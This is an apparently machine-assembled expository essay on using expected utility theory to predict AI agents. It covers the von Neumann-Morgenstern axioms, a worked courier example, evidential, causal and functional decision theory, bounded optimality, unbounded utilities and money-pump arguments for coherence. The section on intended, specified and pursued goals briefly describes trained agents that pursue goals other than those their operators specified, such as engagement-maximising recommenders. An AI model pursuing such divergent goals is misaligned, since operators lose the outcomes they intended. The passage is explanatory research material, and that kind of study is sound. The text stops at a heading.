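# Predicting goal-directed agents by expected utility when their goals are incoherent or wrongly specified

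## Expected utility, preferences and specified goals

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. It scores each of an agent's options by multiplying the value the agent places on each possible result by that result's probability, then adding the products. Philosophers and economists developed the theory for human choices, and researchers now apply it to AI systems too. Here, an agent is anything that chooses between options based on a goal and beliefs about the world. Someone who knows the agent's goal and beliefs can work out which option it will prefer without knowing how it arrives at its choice.

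Buchak's *Decision Theory* traces expected utility to gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money, but the same gamble can be worth more to one person than to another. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli gave the example of a ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing (described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Its average payout is 10,000 ducats, yet a pauper would be foolish to pay 9,000 for it, while a rich man might sensibly do so. Bernoulli therefore averaged the utility, or usefulness, of money instead, using the same curve (the logarithm of total wealth) for everybody. The modern theory doesn't assume a common curve. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive an agent's own utilities from its preferences.

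### Lotteries and preferences

For example, a courier agent could be software that picks a route for each parcel. Its operators have defined its goal by assigning 1 to on-time delivery, 0.4 to late delivery and 0 to no delivery, but they haven't included breakage. The parcel arrives on time with probability 0.9 by the fast route and 0.5 by the slow route. Otherwise it arrives late.

The *outcomes* are the results that the agent cares about for their own sake: on time, late and undelivered. A *lottery* is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, so each route is a lottery. A guaranteed late delivery is also a lottery, in which late has probability 1.

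X ≽ Y means that the agent finds lottery X at least as good as lottery Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent *prefers* X, written X ≻ Y. If both hold, it is *indifferent*, written X ∼ Y. It is hard to tell preference from indifference by watching choices, because an indifferent agent that has to choose will still pick something. Savage (1972, first published 1954) suggested adding a tiny bonus to one of the options. An indifferent agent should then choose the option with the bonus. He admitted that this is slightly circular, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus for that agent.

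A *utility function* u assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how strongly the agent prefers them. The *expected utility* of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, with the probabilities as weights:

EU(L) = Σ p(o) · u(o), summing over the outcomes o.

### The four axioms and the theorem

An agent's preferences may not fit any such average. In the usual modern form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they do exactly when they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. Let X, Y and Z be any lotteries, and let pX + (1 − p)Z be the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

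- *Completeness.* X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence.* If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, leaves the preference as it was.
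- *Continuity.* If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. A small enough chance of the worst does not spoil the best, and a small enough chance of the best does not rescue the worst.

Even an agent that always has to choose something can have incomplete preferences, so completeness is a less harmless assumption than it looks. The agent can lack a preference between two very different options and still lack it after one option improves slightly. This is a *preferential gap*, which is neither preference nor indifference. Savage considered a theory that would let some options stay incomparable. He guessed that it would "prove a blind alley", but allowed that only a real attempt could settle the matter.

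To see independence, suppose the courier faces a one-in-five chance that the depot stays shut and no parcel leaves. That chance is the same for both routes, so a courier that prefers the fast route should still prefer to plan on it. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues point out in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (2016) that John Nash and Jacob Marschak were the first to state this axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern never did. Continuity implies that people would accept some small enough chance of death for $10. Many deny that they would, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

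The theorem is this. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Preferences of this kind are *coherent*: they maximise the expectation of a single utility function.

The courier's utility of 0.4 for late delivery illustrates how the axioms produce utilities. The courier's best outcome is on-time delivery, its worst is no delivery, and late delivery lies somewhere between. The axioms ensure that the courier is indifferent between certain late delivery and some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. For this courier, that gamble has a 0.4 chance of on-time delivery and a 0.6 chance of no delivery. It would give up certain late delivery for a gamble with a higher chance of on-time delivery, but not for one with a lower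 chance.

Independence then allows a substitution. Wherever late delivery turns up inside a lottery, the equivalent mixture can take its place without changing how much the agent likes the whole. The fast route contains a 0.1 chance of late delivery, which becomes a 0.04 chance of on-time delivery and a 0.06 chance of none. The fast route is therefore as good to the courier as a 0.94 chance of on-time delivery with a 0.06 chance of none. The same substitution turns the slow route into a 0.70 chance of on-time delivery with a 0.30 chance of none. Both routes are now gambles on the same two outcomes, and the courier prefers the one with more chance of the better outcome. Those chances are the expected utilities:

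EU(fast) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

EU(slow) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70

So the prediction is that the courier takes the fast route.

This prediction holds for any value of late delivery below 1, not just 0.4, because the fast route only swaps some chance of late delivery for the same chance of on-time delivery. The exact value matters once an option risks no delivery at all. A shortcut that gets the parcel there on time half the time, and otherwise not at all, has an expected utility of 0.5. A courier that values late delivery at 0.4 takes the shortcut over a certain late delivery, and one that values it at 0.6 does not, although both rank the three outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. If staying dry without the umbrella is worth 10, staying dry with it 5 and getting wet 0, taking the umbrella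 has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If the values are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, by 4.4 to 4.

However, the theorem fixes u only up to scale and zero point. If u represents the agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. For example, multiplying the courier's utilities by 10 and adding 5 changes them to 15, 9 and 5. The routes then score 14.4 and 12, and the courier still takes the fast one. Late delivery is still four-tenths of the way up from no delivery to on-time delivery. The 0 for no delivery does not mean that the courier is untroubled by it, and the theorem gives no basis for comparing this courier's 1 with another agent's 1.

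### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Taking the fast route, for example, yields on-time delivery if the road is clear and late delivery if it is jammed. An agent that would rather stake a prize on a clear road than on a coin landing heads thinks the clear road is more likely than heads. Savage showed that enough such preferences, if they satisfy his axioms, determine exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed except for its scale and zero point. But the agent must have preferences even over acts that nobody could perform, such as one that delivers the parcel on time in a world where every road is under water. The philosopher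 Richard Jeffrey avoided this requirement by assigning both probability and desirability to propositions, including acts, and weighting each way an act could turn out by its probability given the act. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem behind Jeffrey's theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, can allow two probability functions to fit the same preferences even though they differ on which of two events is more likely.

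Both approaches use the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a pizza drone that has a friendly goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. To predict this, an observer has to use the drone's map, since the true map would give the wrong answer. The courier's 0.9 and 0.5 are likewise its own estimates, which may not match the actual roads.

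### Advising, describing and designing

We can use the mathematics of expected utility to advise an agent, describe it or help build it. Savage mainly intended it as advice. He treated his postulates as something like rules of logic, which he used to "police my own decisions for consistency". As a prediction of people's behavior, he thought they made only a "crude and shallow empirical theory", useful in limited domains.

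The economist Maurice Allais found choices that support Savage's caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is changed to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, preferring 33 chances in 100 of $2,500 to 34 chances in 100 of $2,400. The switch violates independence because the change was the same in both options, and no utility function fits both choices. These choices may be only mistakes if the theory is used to give advice, but they make it false as a description of how these people choose.

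Expected utility can still describe an agent who makes some incoherent choices. Buchak distinguishes psychologists' models of choice, which include people's regular departures from expected utility, from philosophers' practice of inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. For that practice, she recommends looking for the nearest coherent set of preferences. For example, if someone carries an umbrella whenever the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but once leaves it at home under a black sky, we can still infer that they dislike getting wet. This works when most of the agent's choices are coherent, and Buchak accepts that some agents' preferences will not be close to any coherent set.

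Predicting an agent's choices is a descriptive use of expected utility. It requires only that the agent chooses *as if* it were maximising expected utility, which is how Levine reads the theorem. The theorem does not establish whether anything inside the agent corresponds to the numbers used in the calculation.

Engineers work in the opposite direction, starting from a function and trying to produce an agent that maximises it. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the dominant technique for training AI agents, scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so encodes an objective explicitly. It is sometimes possible to predict what the finished agent will do from the function the engineers wrote.

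### Intended, specified and pursued goals

Predicting an agent's behaviour from the expected utility of its goal is risky because "the agent's goal" can mean several things. The *intended goal* is what the people who set the task want. The *specified goal* is the instruction, reward or utility function they wrote down. The *pursued goal* is the utility function that best describes what the agent actually works towards.

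The intended and specified goals differ when something that matters is left out or is hard to measure. Levine's example is a content recommender whose makers intend it to benefit users but score it by the time users spend on the platform. Material that leaves people angry or misinformed can score well because it holds their attention. The courier's operators made a simpler mistake. They want parcels to arrive on time and intact, but they specified only the timing. Their list therefore gives a broken parcel that arrives on time a 1, the same as an intact one.

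The goal an agent pursues can also differ from the one specified. Levine warns that an agent trained to maximise a reward often does not seek that reward once it is in use, especially when the setting differs from training, and that no theory yet predicts from the training process what an agent will pursue. A courier trained on the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0 might have learned to reach the address quickly, which in training always went together with delivering the parcel.

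Even when the courier's beliefs are known, the prediction that it takes the fast route therefore rests on two assumptions. One is that its preferences are coherent. A courier that preferred the fast route to the slow one, the slow one to a third, and the third to the fast one would have no utility function to put into the formula. The usual reason for expecting capable agents to have coherent preferences is that others could exploit incoherent ones through a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off. The other assumption is that 1, 0.4 and 0 reflect the goals the courier actually pursues, which may differ from what its operators had in mind. If the fast route is full of potholes but the courier pursues exactly what the operators wrote down, it will still take that route, as the calculation predicts.

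## What expected utility is computed over: actions, policies and algorithms

The courier's choice between routes rested on numbers such as 0.9, its chance of arriving on time by the fast route. Each of these is the probability of a result on the supposition that the courier takes a particular route. In general, let a world W be one complete way that things might turn out, as far as the agent can tell. The expected utility of an action A is then

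EU(A) = Σ u(W) · P_A(W), summing over the worlds W,

where P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing that the agent does A. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, notes that rival decision theories share this formula and disagree only about P_A. Often the disagreement makes no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, show that three of these theories agree whenever an action tells the agent nothing about the world beyond the action's own effects, as we have assumed for the courier. They can disagree when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, which is a realistic prospect for software that other people can read.

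### Three readings of "supposing"

In Gallow's example Pay for Ignorance, an imaginary superintelligent agent named Sia wants only paperclips and values each new one as much as the last. Yesterday a predictor analysed Sia's program to find out whether Sia would hand over one paperclip today. If the predictor found that Sia would, it gave Sia 100 paperclips in advance. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia knows all of this. At stage 1, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction, or keep them and hear it. At stage 2, Sia decides whether to hand over the one paperclip.

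Take stage 2 first, and suppose that Sia has not heard the prediction. Leaving aside the 90 paperclips, which are gone by then, Sia's possible totals are:

| | Predictor expected payment | Predictor expected no payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sia pays 1 | 99 | −1 |
| Sia pays nothing | 100 | 0 |

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Sia's choice depends on how it calculates P_A.

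An *evidential* agent uses the ordinary conditional probability P(W | A), so its action counts as evidence about the world. If Sia pays, the predictor almost certainly expected that, and Sia has 99 paperclips. If Sia doesn't pay, the predictor almost certainly expected that, and Sia has none. An evidential Sia therefore pays.

A *causal* agent counts only what its action would bring about. The predictor has already made its prediction, so Sia assigns the same probability q to having received the 100 paperclips whether or not it pays. Paying has an expected utility of 100q − 1 and not paying has 100q, so a causal Sia keeps its paperclip whatever q is. The predictor foresaw this too, so Sia never received the 100 paperclips.

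Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, put the difference in two lines. Let s be a hidden fact, such as yesterday's prediction, and let e be the result. Summing over the possible values of s,

evidential: P_A(e) = Σ P(e | s, A) · P(s | A)

causal: P_A(e) = Σ P(e | s, A) · P(s)

Only the last factor differs. The causal agent doesn't revise its opinion of the hidden fact in the light of its own action.

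A *functional* agent supposes that its decision procedure has a certain output, and that the output is the same wherever anyone runs or accurately models the procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) contrasts this with asking which physical action would have the best results. The predictor made its prediction by studying Sia's program, so a functional Sia supposes that the prediction changes with the program's output. It compares 99 for paying with 0 for not paying, so it pays.

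Evidential and functional agents make the same choice here, but Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmail letter to which they respond differently. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house is sound, so an evidential agent pays. Causal and functional agents refuse, because neither the payment nor the procedure that leads to it affects whether the house has termites.

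An evidential Sia and a functional Sia also act differently if the predictor has just told Sia that it expected payment. The evidential Sia can learn nothing more about the prediction from its own action, so it prefers 100 paperclips to 99 and pays nothing. (It must assign a tiny probability to the predictor being wrong, or it could not evaluate the option of not paying.) The functional Sia still pays, because if its program kept the paperclip on hearing this news, the predictor would have foreseen this yesterday and withheld the 100.

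Yudkowsky and Soares work through the same reasoning with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw both boxes full. An agent that follows functional decision theory and sees two full boxes values leaving the $1,000 at a little over $990,000 and taking it at no more than $11,000, because it counts the possibility that it would have found the second box empty. The critical reply *On Functional Decision Theory* argues that it is rational to take both boxes, which guarantees an extra $1,000, even though people who irrationally leave the $1,000 usually end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, judge a decision theory by how well its followers do.

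That dispute is about which reading an agent should use. To predict an agent, an observer needs to know which reading it uses, since agents with the same goal and information can act differently if they use different readings. The functional reading is also harder to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a general method for working out what else would change if a program's output were different, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

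The problem also doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high enough, the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. If Sia's predictor is right with probability r, an evidential Sia that hasn't heard the prediction compares the expected utility of paying, 100r − 1, with that of not paying, 100(1 − r), and pays whenever r is above 0.505.

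### Deciding again or keeping to a plan

At stage 1, an evidential Sia has to consider its own later choice. Its best course would be to pay nothing now and one paperclip later, ending with 99. But if it pays nothing now, it will hear the prediction, and then it will no longer want to pay.

A *sophisticated* agent decides afresh at each stage and plans around what it expects to do later. It works backwards from the last stage. If Sia pays nothing at stage 1, it will pay nothing at stage 2 either and end with 0. If it pays 90 to stay ignorant, it will then pay the one paperclip and end with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9. A sophisticated evidential Sia therefore pays 90 paperclips to avoid free information.

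A *resolute* agent chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if a later step no longer maximises expected utility when the agent reaches it. A resolute evidential Sia pays only the one paperclip and ends with 99. Gallow adds that the same Sia would not pay if it started at stage 2 already knowing the prediction, because it would have no earlier plan to keep. So predicting a resolute agent requires some knowledge of its past.

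Gallow works out these figures for an evidential agent. The same payoffs give the following results for all three readings:

| Reading of "supposing" | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | pays 90, then 1; ends with 9 | pays only 1; ends with 99 |
| Causal | pays nothing; ends with 0 | pays nothing; ends with 0 |
| Functional | pays only 1; ends with 99 | pays only 1; ends with 99 |

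Gallow remarks that the point does not depend on Sia being evidential. That is true of the distinction between sophisticated and resolute choice, but illustrating it with a causal agent would take a different example. The prediction is already a day old when Sia makes any plan, so no plan that includes paying looks worthwhile to a causal Sia. If an observer sees Sia pay nothing at either stage, Sia may be causal, or it may be evidential and have made a mistake, at stage 1 by sophisticated standards or at stage 2 by resolute ones.

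An agent that can bind its later self behaves like a resolute one, but whether a causal agent chooses to bind itself depends on timing. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its prediction and refuses if it has. Evidential agents don't need the contract, but in another version they refuse to look inside the closed box before choosing, for the same reason that Sia pays to stay ignorant.

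### Policies

Sia's plans are simple *policies*. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities of acting, for every history it might observe. Its expected utility has the same form as before, with complete histories h in place of worlds:

EU(π) = Σ u(h) · P_π(h), summing over the histories h.

Suppose the courier can listen to a free and reliable traffic report before it sets off. One policy is to take the fast route if the report is clear and the slow route if there is a jam. The fast route is clear with probability 0.9, and the slow route is worth 0.70 (assuming a jam on one road doesn't affect the other), so this policy has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.97. Always taking the fast route is worth only 0.94.

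A policy can also be random, but in an ordinary choice this doesn't help the agent. Ortega, Braun and colleagues explain in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) that the expected utility of a random choice is the weighted average of the expected utilities of the actions it might select, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An ideal agent's choice is therefore predictable unless its best options tie.

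Policies make "supposing" ambiguous again for evidential agents, which can treat either their whole policy or only their next action as evidence. Everitt and colleagues imagine a parasite that causes unpleasant symptoms and makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. If the agent treats its whole policy as evidence, it concludes from its plan not to pet the kitten that it probably doesn't have the parasite, so it skips the doctor. If it treats only its next action as evidence, it goes to the doctor. Causal agents don't face this ambiguity because they don't treat their own choices as evidence.

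AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, calculates expected reward across every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected total reward under this weighting, though others may do better in a particular environment. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach from rewards to a general class of utility functions. However, even this ideal agent's behaviour depends on the weights as well as the goal, and the weights depend partly on an arbitrary choice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, because it may stick permanently to a mediocre policy that does tolerably well in the real environment.

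### Programs and bounded optimality

A policy specifies what to do in each situation, but the agent's machine may be too slow to work that out in time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end will find the best move, but it will lose on time long before it has finished. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, therefore compare programs instead of moves. Running a program l on a machine M in an environment E produces a particular course of events. V(l, M, E) is the utility of that course of events, including the effects of any delay. If the designer doesn't know which environment the agent will face, the value of the program is an average:

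V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · V(l, M, E), summing over the possible environments E.

A *perfectly rational* agent follows the best conceivable policy, even if no program could carry it out in time. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the highest-value program its machine can run.

Suppose the courier can choose between two programs for picking a route. A thorough planner always finds the fast route, but it takes so long that the chance of arriving on time falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A quick heuristic, or rule of thumb, picks the fast route 90% of the time and the slow route otherwise, with no delay. Their expected utilities are

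EU(planner) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76

EU(heuristic) = 0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.916

The courier prefers to run the heuristic, even though one time in ten this means taking the route it likes less. An observer who compared only the routes would predict the fast route for every parcel and be wrong about a tenth of them. The preference also depends on the processor, since on a faster one the planner might cause no delay, and its score of 0.94 would then beat the heuristic's. The two programs have equal scores when the courier has a 0.86 chance of arriving on time after running the planner.

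The value of careful thought also depends on when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The slowest procedure has only a 0.3 chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. The 5-second procedure has a 0.5 chance, so its expected value is 0.25. Running all three in order, and using the best answer so far when time runs out, also has an expected value of 0.25. If the agent knew the deadline would come at 8 seconds, the slowest procedure would be best.

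Russell and Subramanian assign the utility function to the designer, so the program need not contain it. Their formula therefore predicts which program a designer would install, or which program an agent would choose for itself. An agent that builds a successor can compare candidate programs in the same way, but it also has to choose the successor's goals.

### The cost of the calculation

Finding the best program is a hard problem. Russell and Subramanian could define the best chess program for a personal computer but could not identify it. An agent could try to account for this difficulty by choosing the policy with the highest U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the policy's utility and C(π) is a penalty for the computation needed to evaluate it. Ortega and colleagues object that this creates a new maximisation problem, which also takes computation to solve. Penalising that computation creates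 another problem, and so on without end, and each problem is typically harder than the one before.

Their alternative starts from the agent's default probability Q(x) of choosing each option x. Deliberation changes these to new probabilities P(x), which maximise

Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is the expected utility, and the second measures how far deliberation has moved the agent from its defaults. α sets their relative weight. With a very large α the agent almost always takes the best option, and with α near zero it keeps to its defaults. Maximising the expression makes P(x) proportional to Q(x) · exp(α · U(x)). A courier that starts with even odds between its two routes, worth 0.94 and 0.70, would choose the fast one 90% of the time if α were about 9.2. An observer can use this to predict how often an agent will make mistakes, but must first estimate α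 from the agent's behaviour.

Maximising expected utility doesn't always require calculating it. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* considers an agent that can turn left, turn right, or first work out which is better and then turn. If working it out takes time or effort, turning in the better direction immediately is better than working it out first. Habits and rules of thumb can therefore be good ways to maximise expected utility. But the standard theory assumes that agents know everything that follows from their beliefs, which can make its predictions badly wrong. The chapter's example is an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most adults know, so the theory predicts that anyone who wants the money will collect it, but hardly anyone could.

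The agent also needs a utility for every world it considers, which it may lack if its goal uses concepts it has since abandoned.

### Unbounded utilities

Even unlimited computing power would sometimes not help, because with infinitely many outcomes the sum in the formula may not converge to a finite number. For example, a gamble that yields a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected utility, because each possibility adds 1 to the sum. The courier doesn't have this problem, since it has only three outcomes and its utilities therefore have a highest and a lowest value.

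*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that this problem can affect every policy at once. The theorem concerns an agent that, like AIXI, gives each computable environment at least some positive minimum probability that a program could calculate for that environment. The agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and for any chosen number, a program can find perceptions that guarantee a utility above it. Under these conditions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is undefined for every policy.

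The proof relies on short programs being able to output enormous numbers. As programs get longer, the largest number they can output repeatedly exceeds any limit that a program could calculate in advance. De Blanc constructs environments with utilities as large as these numbers. The probabilities of these environments can't shrink fast enough to compensate, so infinitely many of the environments each add at least 1 to the expected utility sum. The agent receives the same perceptions in these environments whatever it does, so they appear in the calculation for every policy, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

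Sia's utility rises by the same amount with every paperclip, so it has no upper limit. If Sia cared about the paperclips it perceived and had beliefs of the kind de Blanc describes, his result could apply to it. De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the problem: a utility function that depends on more than perceptions, one that no program can compute, a narrower range of possible environments, or a bounded utility function. He considers the last the simplest, since it guarantees a finite expected utility.

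A commenter on *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a LessWrong post, argues that unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extremely good and bad events are unlikely enough. Expected utility would then be finite, but an agent that satisfies de Blanc's conditions can't assign such low probabilities. To do so, it would have to rule out some computable environments altogether or let their probabilities fall faster than any computable rate.

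## The argument that capable agents must have coherent preferences

Nobody can watch the choices of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. Some AI safety researchers have nevertheless argued that any sufficiently capable agent will have coherent preferences, whatever its goals. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow *dominated strategies*. These are plans that some other available plan beats in one respect the agent cares about and matches or beats in all others.
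2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will maximise expected utility.

The conclusion is only that capable agents will choose as if they were maximising expected utility. It doesn't specify their utility functions, and any behaviour fits some utility function unless we restrict what the function may depend on.

The computer scientist Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), where he predicted that AI systems able to improve themselves would converge on the kind of economic agent that von Neumann had described. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he argued that markets and natural selection select against only the irrational behaviour that competitors currently exploit. A self-improving AI could search its own structure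 for every weakness, including those that nobody has found yet, and would have a reason to remove them if doing so didn't take too many resources. In the accompanying paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), he expected such systems to approximate rational economic behaviour.

In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent that doesn't fit economists' utility formalism will sometimes defeat its own purposes. For example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing, however much she likes oranges. She gave four apples for each orange she got and accepted only two or three for each orange she gave up, so no consistent exchange rate fits her trades. Yudkowsky's idea is that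 an agent that avoids such losses must be trading at consistent rates, and that utilities are those rates expressed in an abstract unit.

### A money pump for circular preferences

Circular preferences can arise in quite ordinary ways. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes agents that compare options on several criteria and prefer whichever option wins on most of them. Suppose the courier compares three roads like this, from best to worst:

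- Speed: fast road, slow road, coast road.
- Running cost: slow road, coast road, fast road.
- Safety: coast road, fast road, slow road.

The fast road beats the slow road on speed and safety, the slow road beats the coast road on speed and cost, and the coast road beats the fast road on cost and safety. An agent that prefers whichever road is better on two of the three criteria therefore has cyclic preferences (fast ≻ slow ≻ coast ≻ fast), which no utility function can represent.

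Now suppose that each road requires a pass. The courier has a pass for the fast road and 10 credits, and it would rather have more credits than fewer. It is willing to pay at least 1 credit to replace any pass with one it prefers. A trader offers it three swaps, each for a fee of 1 credit:

| | Pass held | Credits left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | fast | 10 |
| After swapping fast for coast | coast | 9 |
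| After swapping coast for slow | slow | 8 |
| After swapping slow for fast | fast | 7 |

The courier has its original pass back but has lost 3 credits, and the trader can now make the same offers again. If the courier had refused every offer, it would have the same pass and all 10 credits, so it has followed a dominated strategy.

This pump works only on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead to later ones. A courier that knows about all three offers can reason backwards from the last. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with the fast pass and 7 credits. It would rather keep the coast pass and 9 credits, so it will refuse the second swap. It therefore accepts only the first and ends with a pass it prefers to the one it started with.

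For a time many philosophers took this to show that foresight protects agents with circular preferences. In 1997 Rabinowicz found that it doesn't if the trader is persistent and repeats offers that the agent refuses. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a simpler pump that he designed with Rabinowicz. The trader announces these offers in advance:

1. The courier can pay 1 credit to keep its fast pass and end the trading.
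2. If it refuses, it can swap the fast pass for the slow one without a fee, which also ends the trading.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap the fast pass for the coast one without a fee.

A courier that refuses every offer keeps the fast pass for free. But it knows it would accept the third offer, because it prefers the coast road to the fast one. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between the slow pass and the coast pass, and would take the slow one. So at the first offer, it is choosing between the slow pass and paying 1 credit for the fast pass. It prefers the fast pass even at that price, so it pays 1 credit for a pass it already had.

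Critics of backward reasoning object that an agent that has just chosen irrationally may have no reason to trust its later choices. The objection applies to the pump with repeated offers but not to this one, because every offer that the courier expects to accept ends the trading. Gustafsson also shows that a longer series of offers can make the agent pay any amount, if an equal change in wealth doesn't affect its preferences between the passes.

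Rabinowicz accepts that agents with circular preferences can be exploited but doubts that this alone makes the preferences irrational. The argument about AI depends only on the prediction that capable agents will avoid the resulting losses, whether or not circular preferences are irrational.

### A money pump for the Allais choices

Preferences can also violate independence, as Allais's choices do. Yudkowsky uses a simplified version of them:

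- 1A: $1 million for certain.
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. If we give $0 a utility of 0, the preference for 1A requires

u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

The preference for 2B requires 0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million). Doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first requirement.

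Yudkowsky's money pump relies on the second pair of options being the first pair with a coin toss added. A switch starts at A. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the agent plays 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss, the agent is choosing between 2A and 2B and prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, it is choosing between 1A and 1B and prefers 1A, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. It has then lost two pennies, and the switch is where it began. If the coin lands heads, it has lost one penny, so in both cases it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

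An agent with foresight would again avoid the loss, since it would realise that it was going to move the switch back. In Gustafsson's version, the trader charges the agent before the toss. The agent starts with 2B, a coin toss that leads to nothing on heads and to 1B on tails. For a penny, the trader will agree to make no further offers. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to replace 1B with 1A, and the agent knows that it would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing 2A. The agent prefers 2B less a penny to 2A, so it pays, although it could have kept 2B for free by refusing both offers.

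The hundred-ticket version of Allais's choices needs a more elaborate money pump, because the agent never chooses between two gambles with the shared part removed. People prefer the certain $2,400 in the first pair and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. Suppose an agent with these preferences holds a package that gives it one of two gambles, depending on a coin toss. Heads gives it the gamble it likes less from the first pair, and tails gives it the one it likes less from the second. After the toss, the trader will let it pay $2 to swap that gamble for the one it prefers from the same pair.

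The agent would accept either swap. But before the toss, the package gives it a 16.5% chance of $2,500, a 50% chance of $2,400 and a 33.5% chance of nothing. Planning to swap on both heads and tails leaves those chances unchanged. The agent can foresee that it will pay $2 without improving its chances, so it will pay $1 in advance to stop the offers. It could have kept the package for free by refusing to swap. The pump works only if the agent dislikes paying for unchanged odds, which even defenders of the Allais choices accept.

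### What the pumps assume

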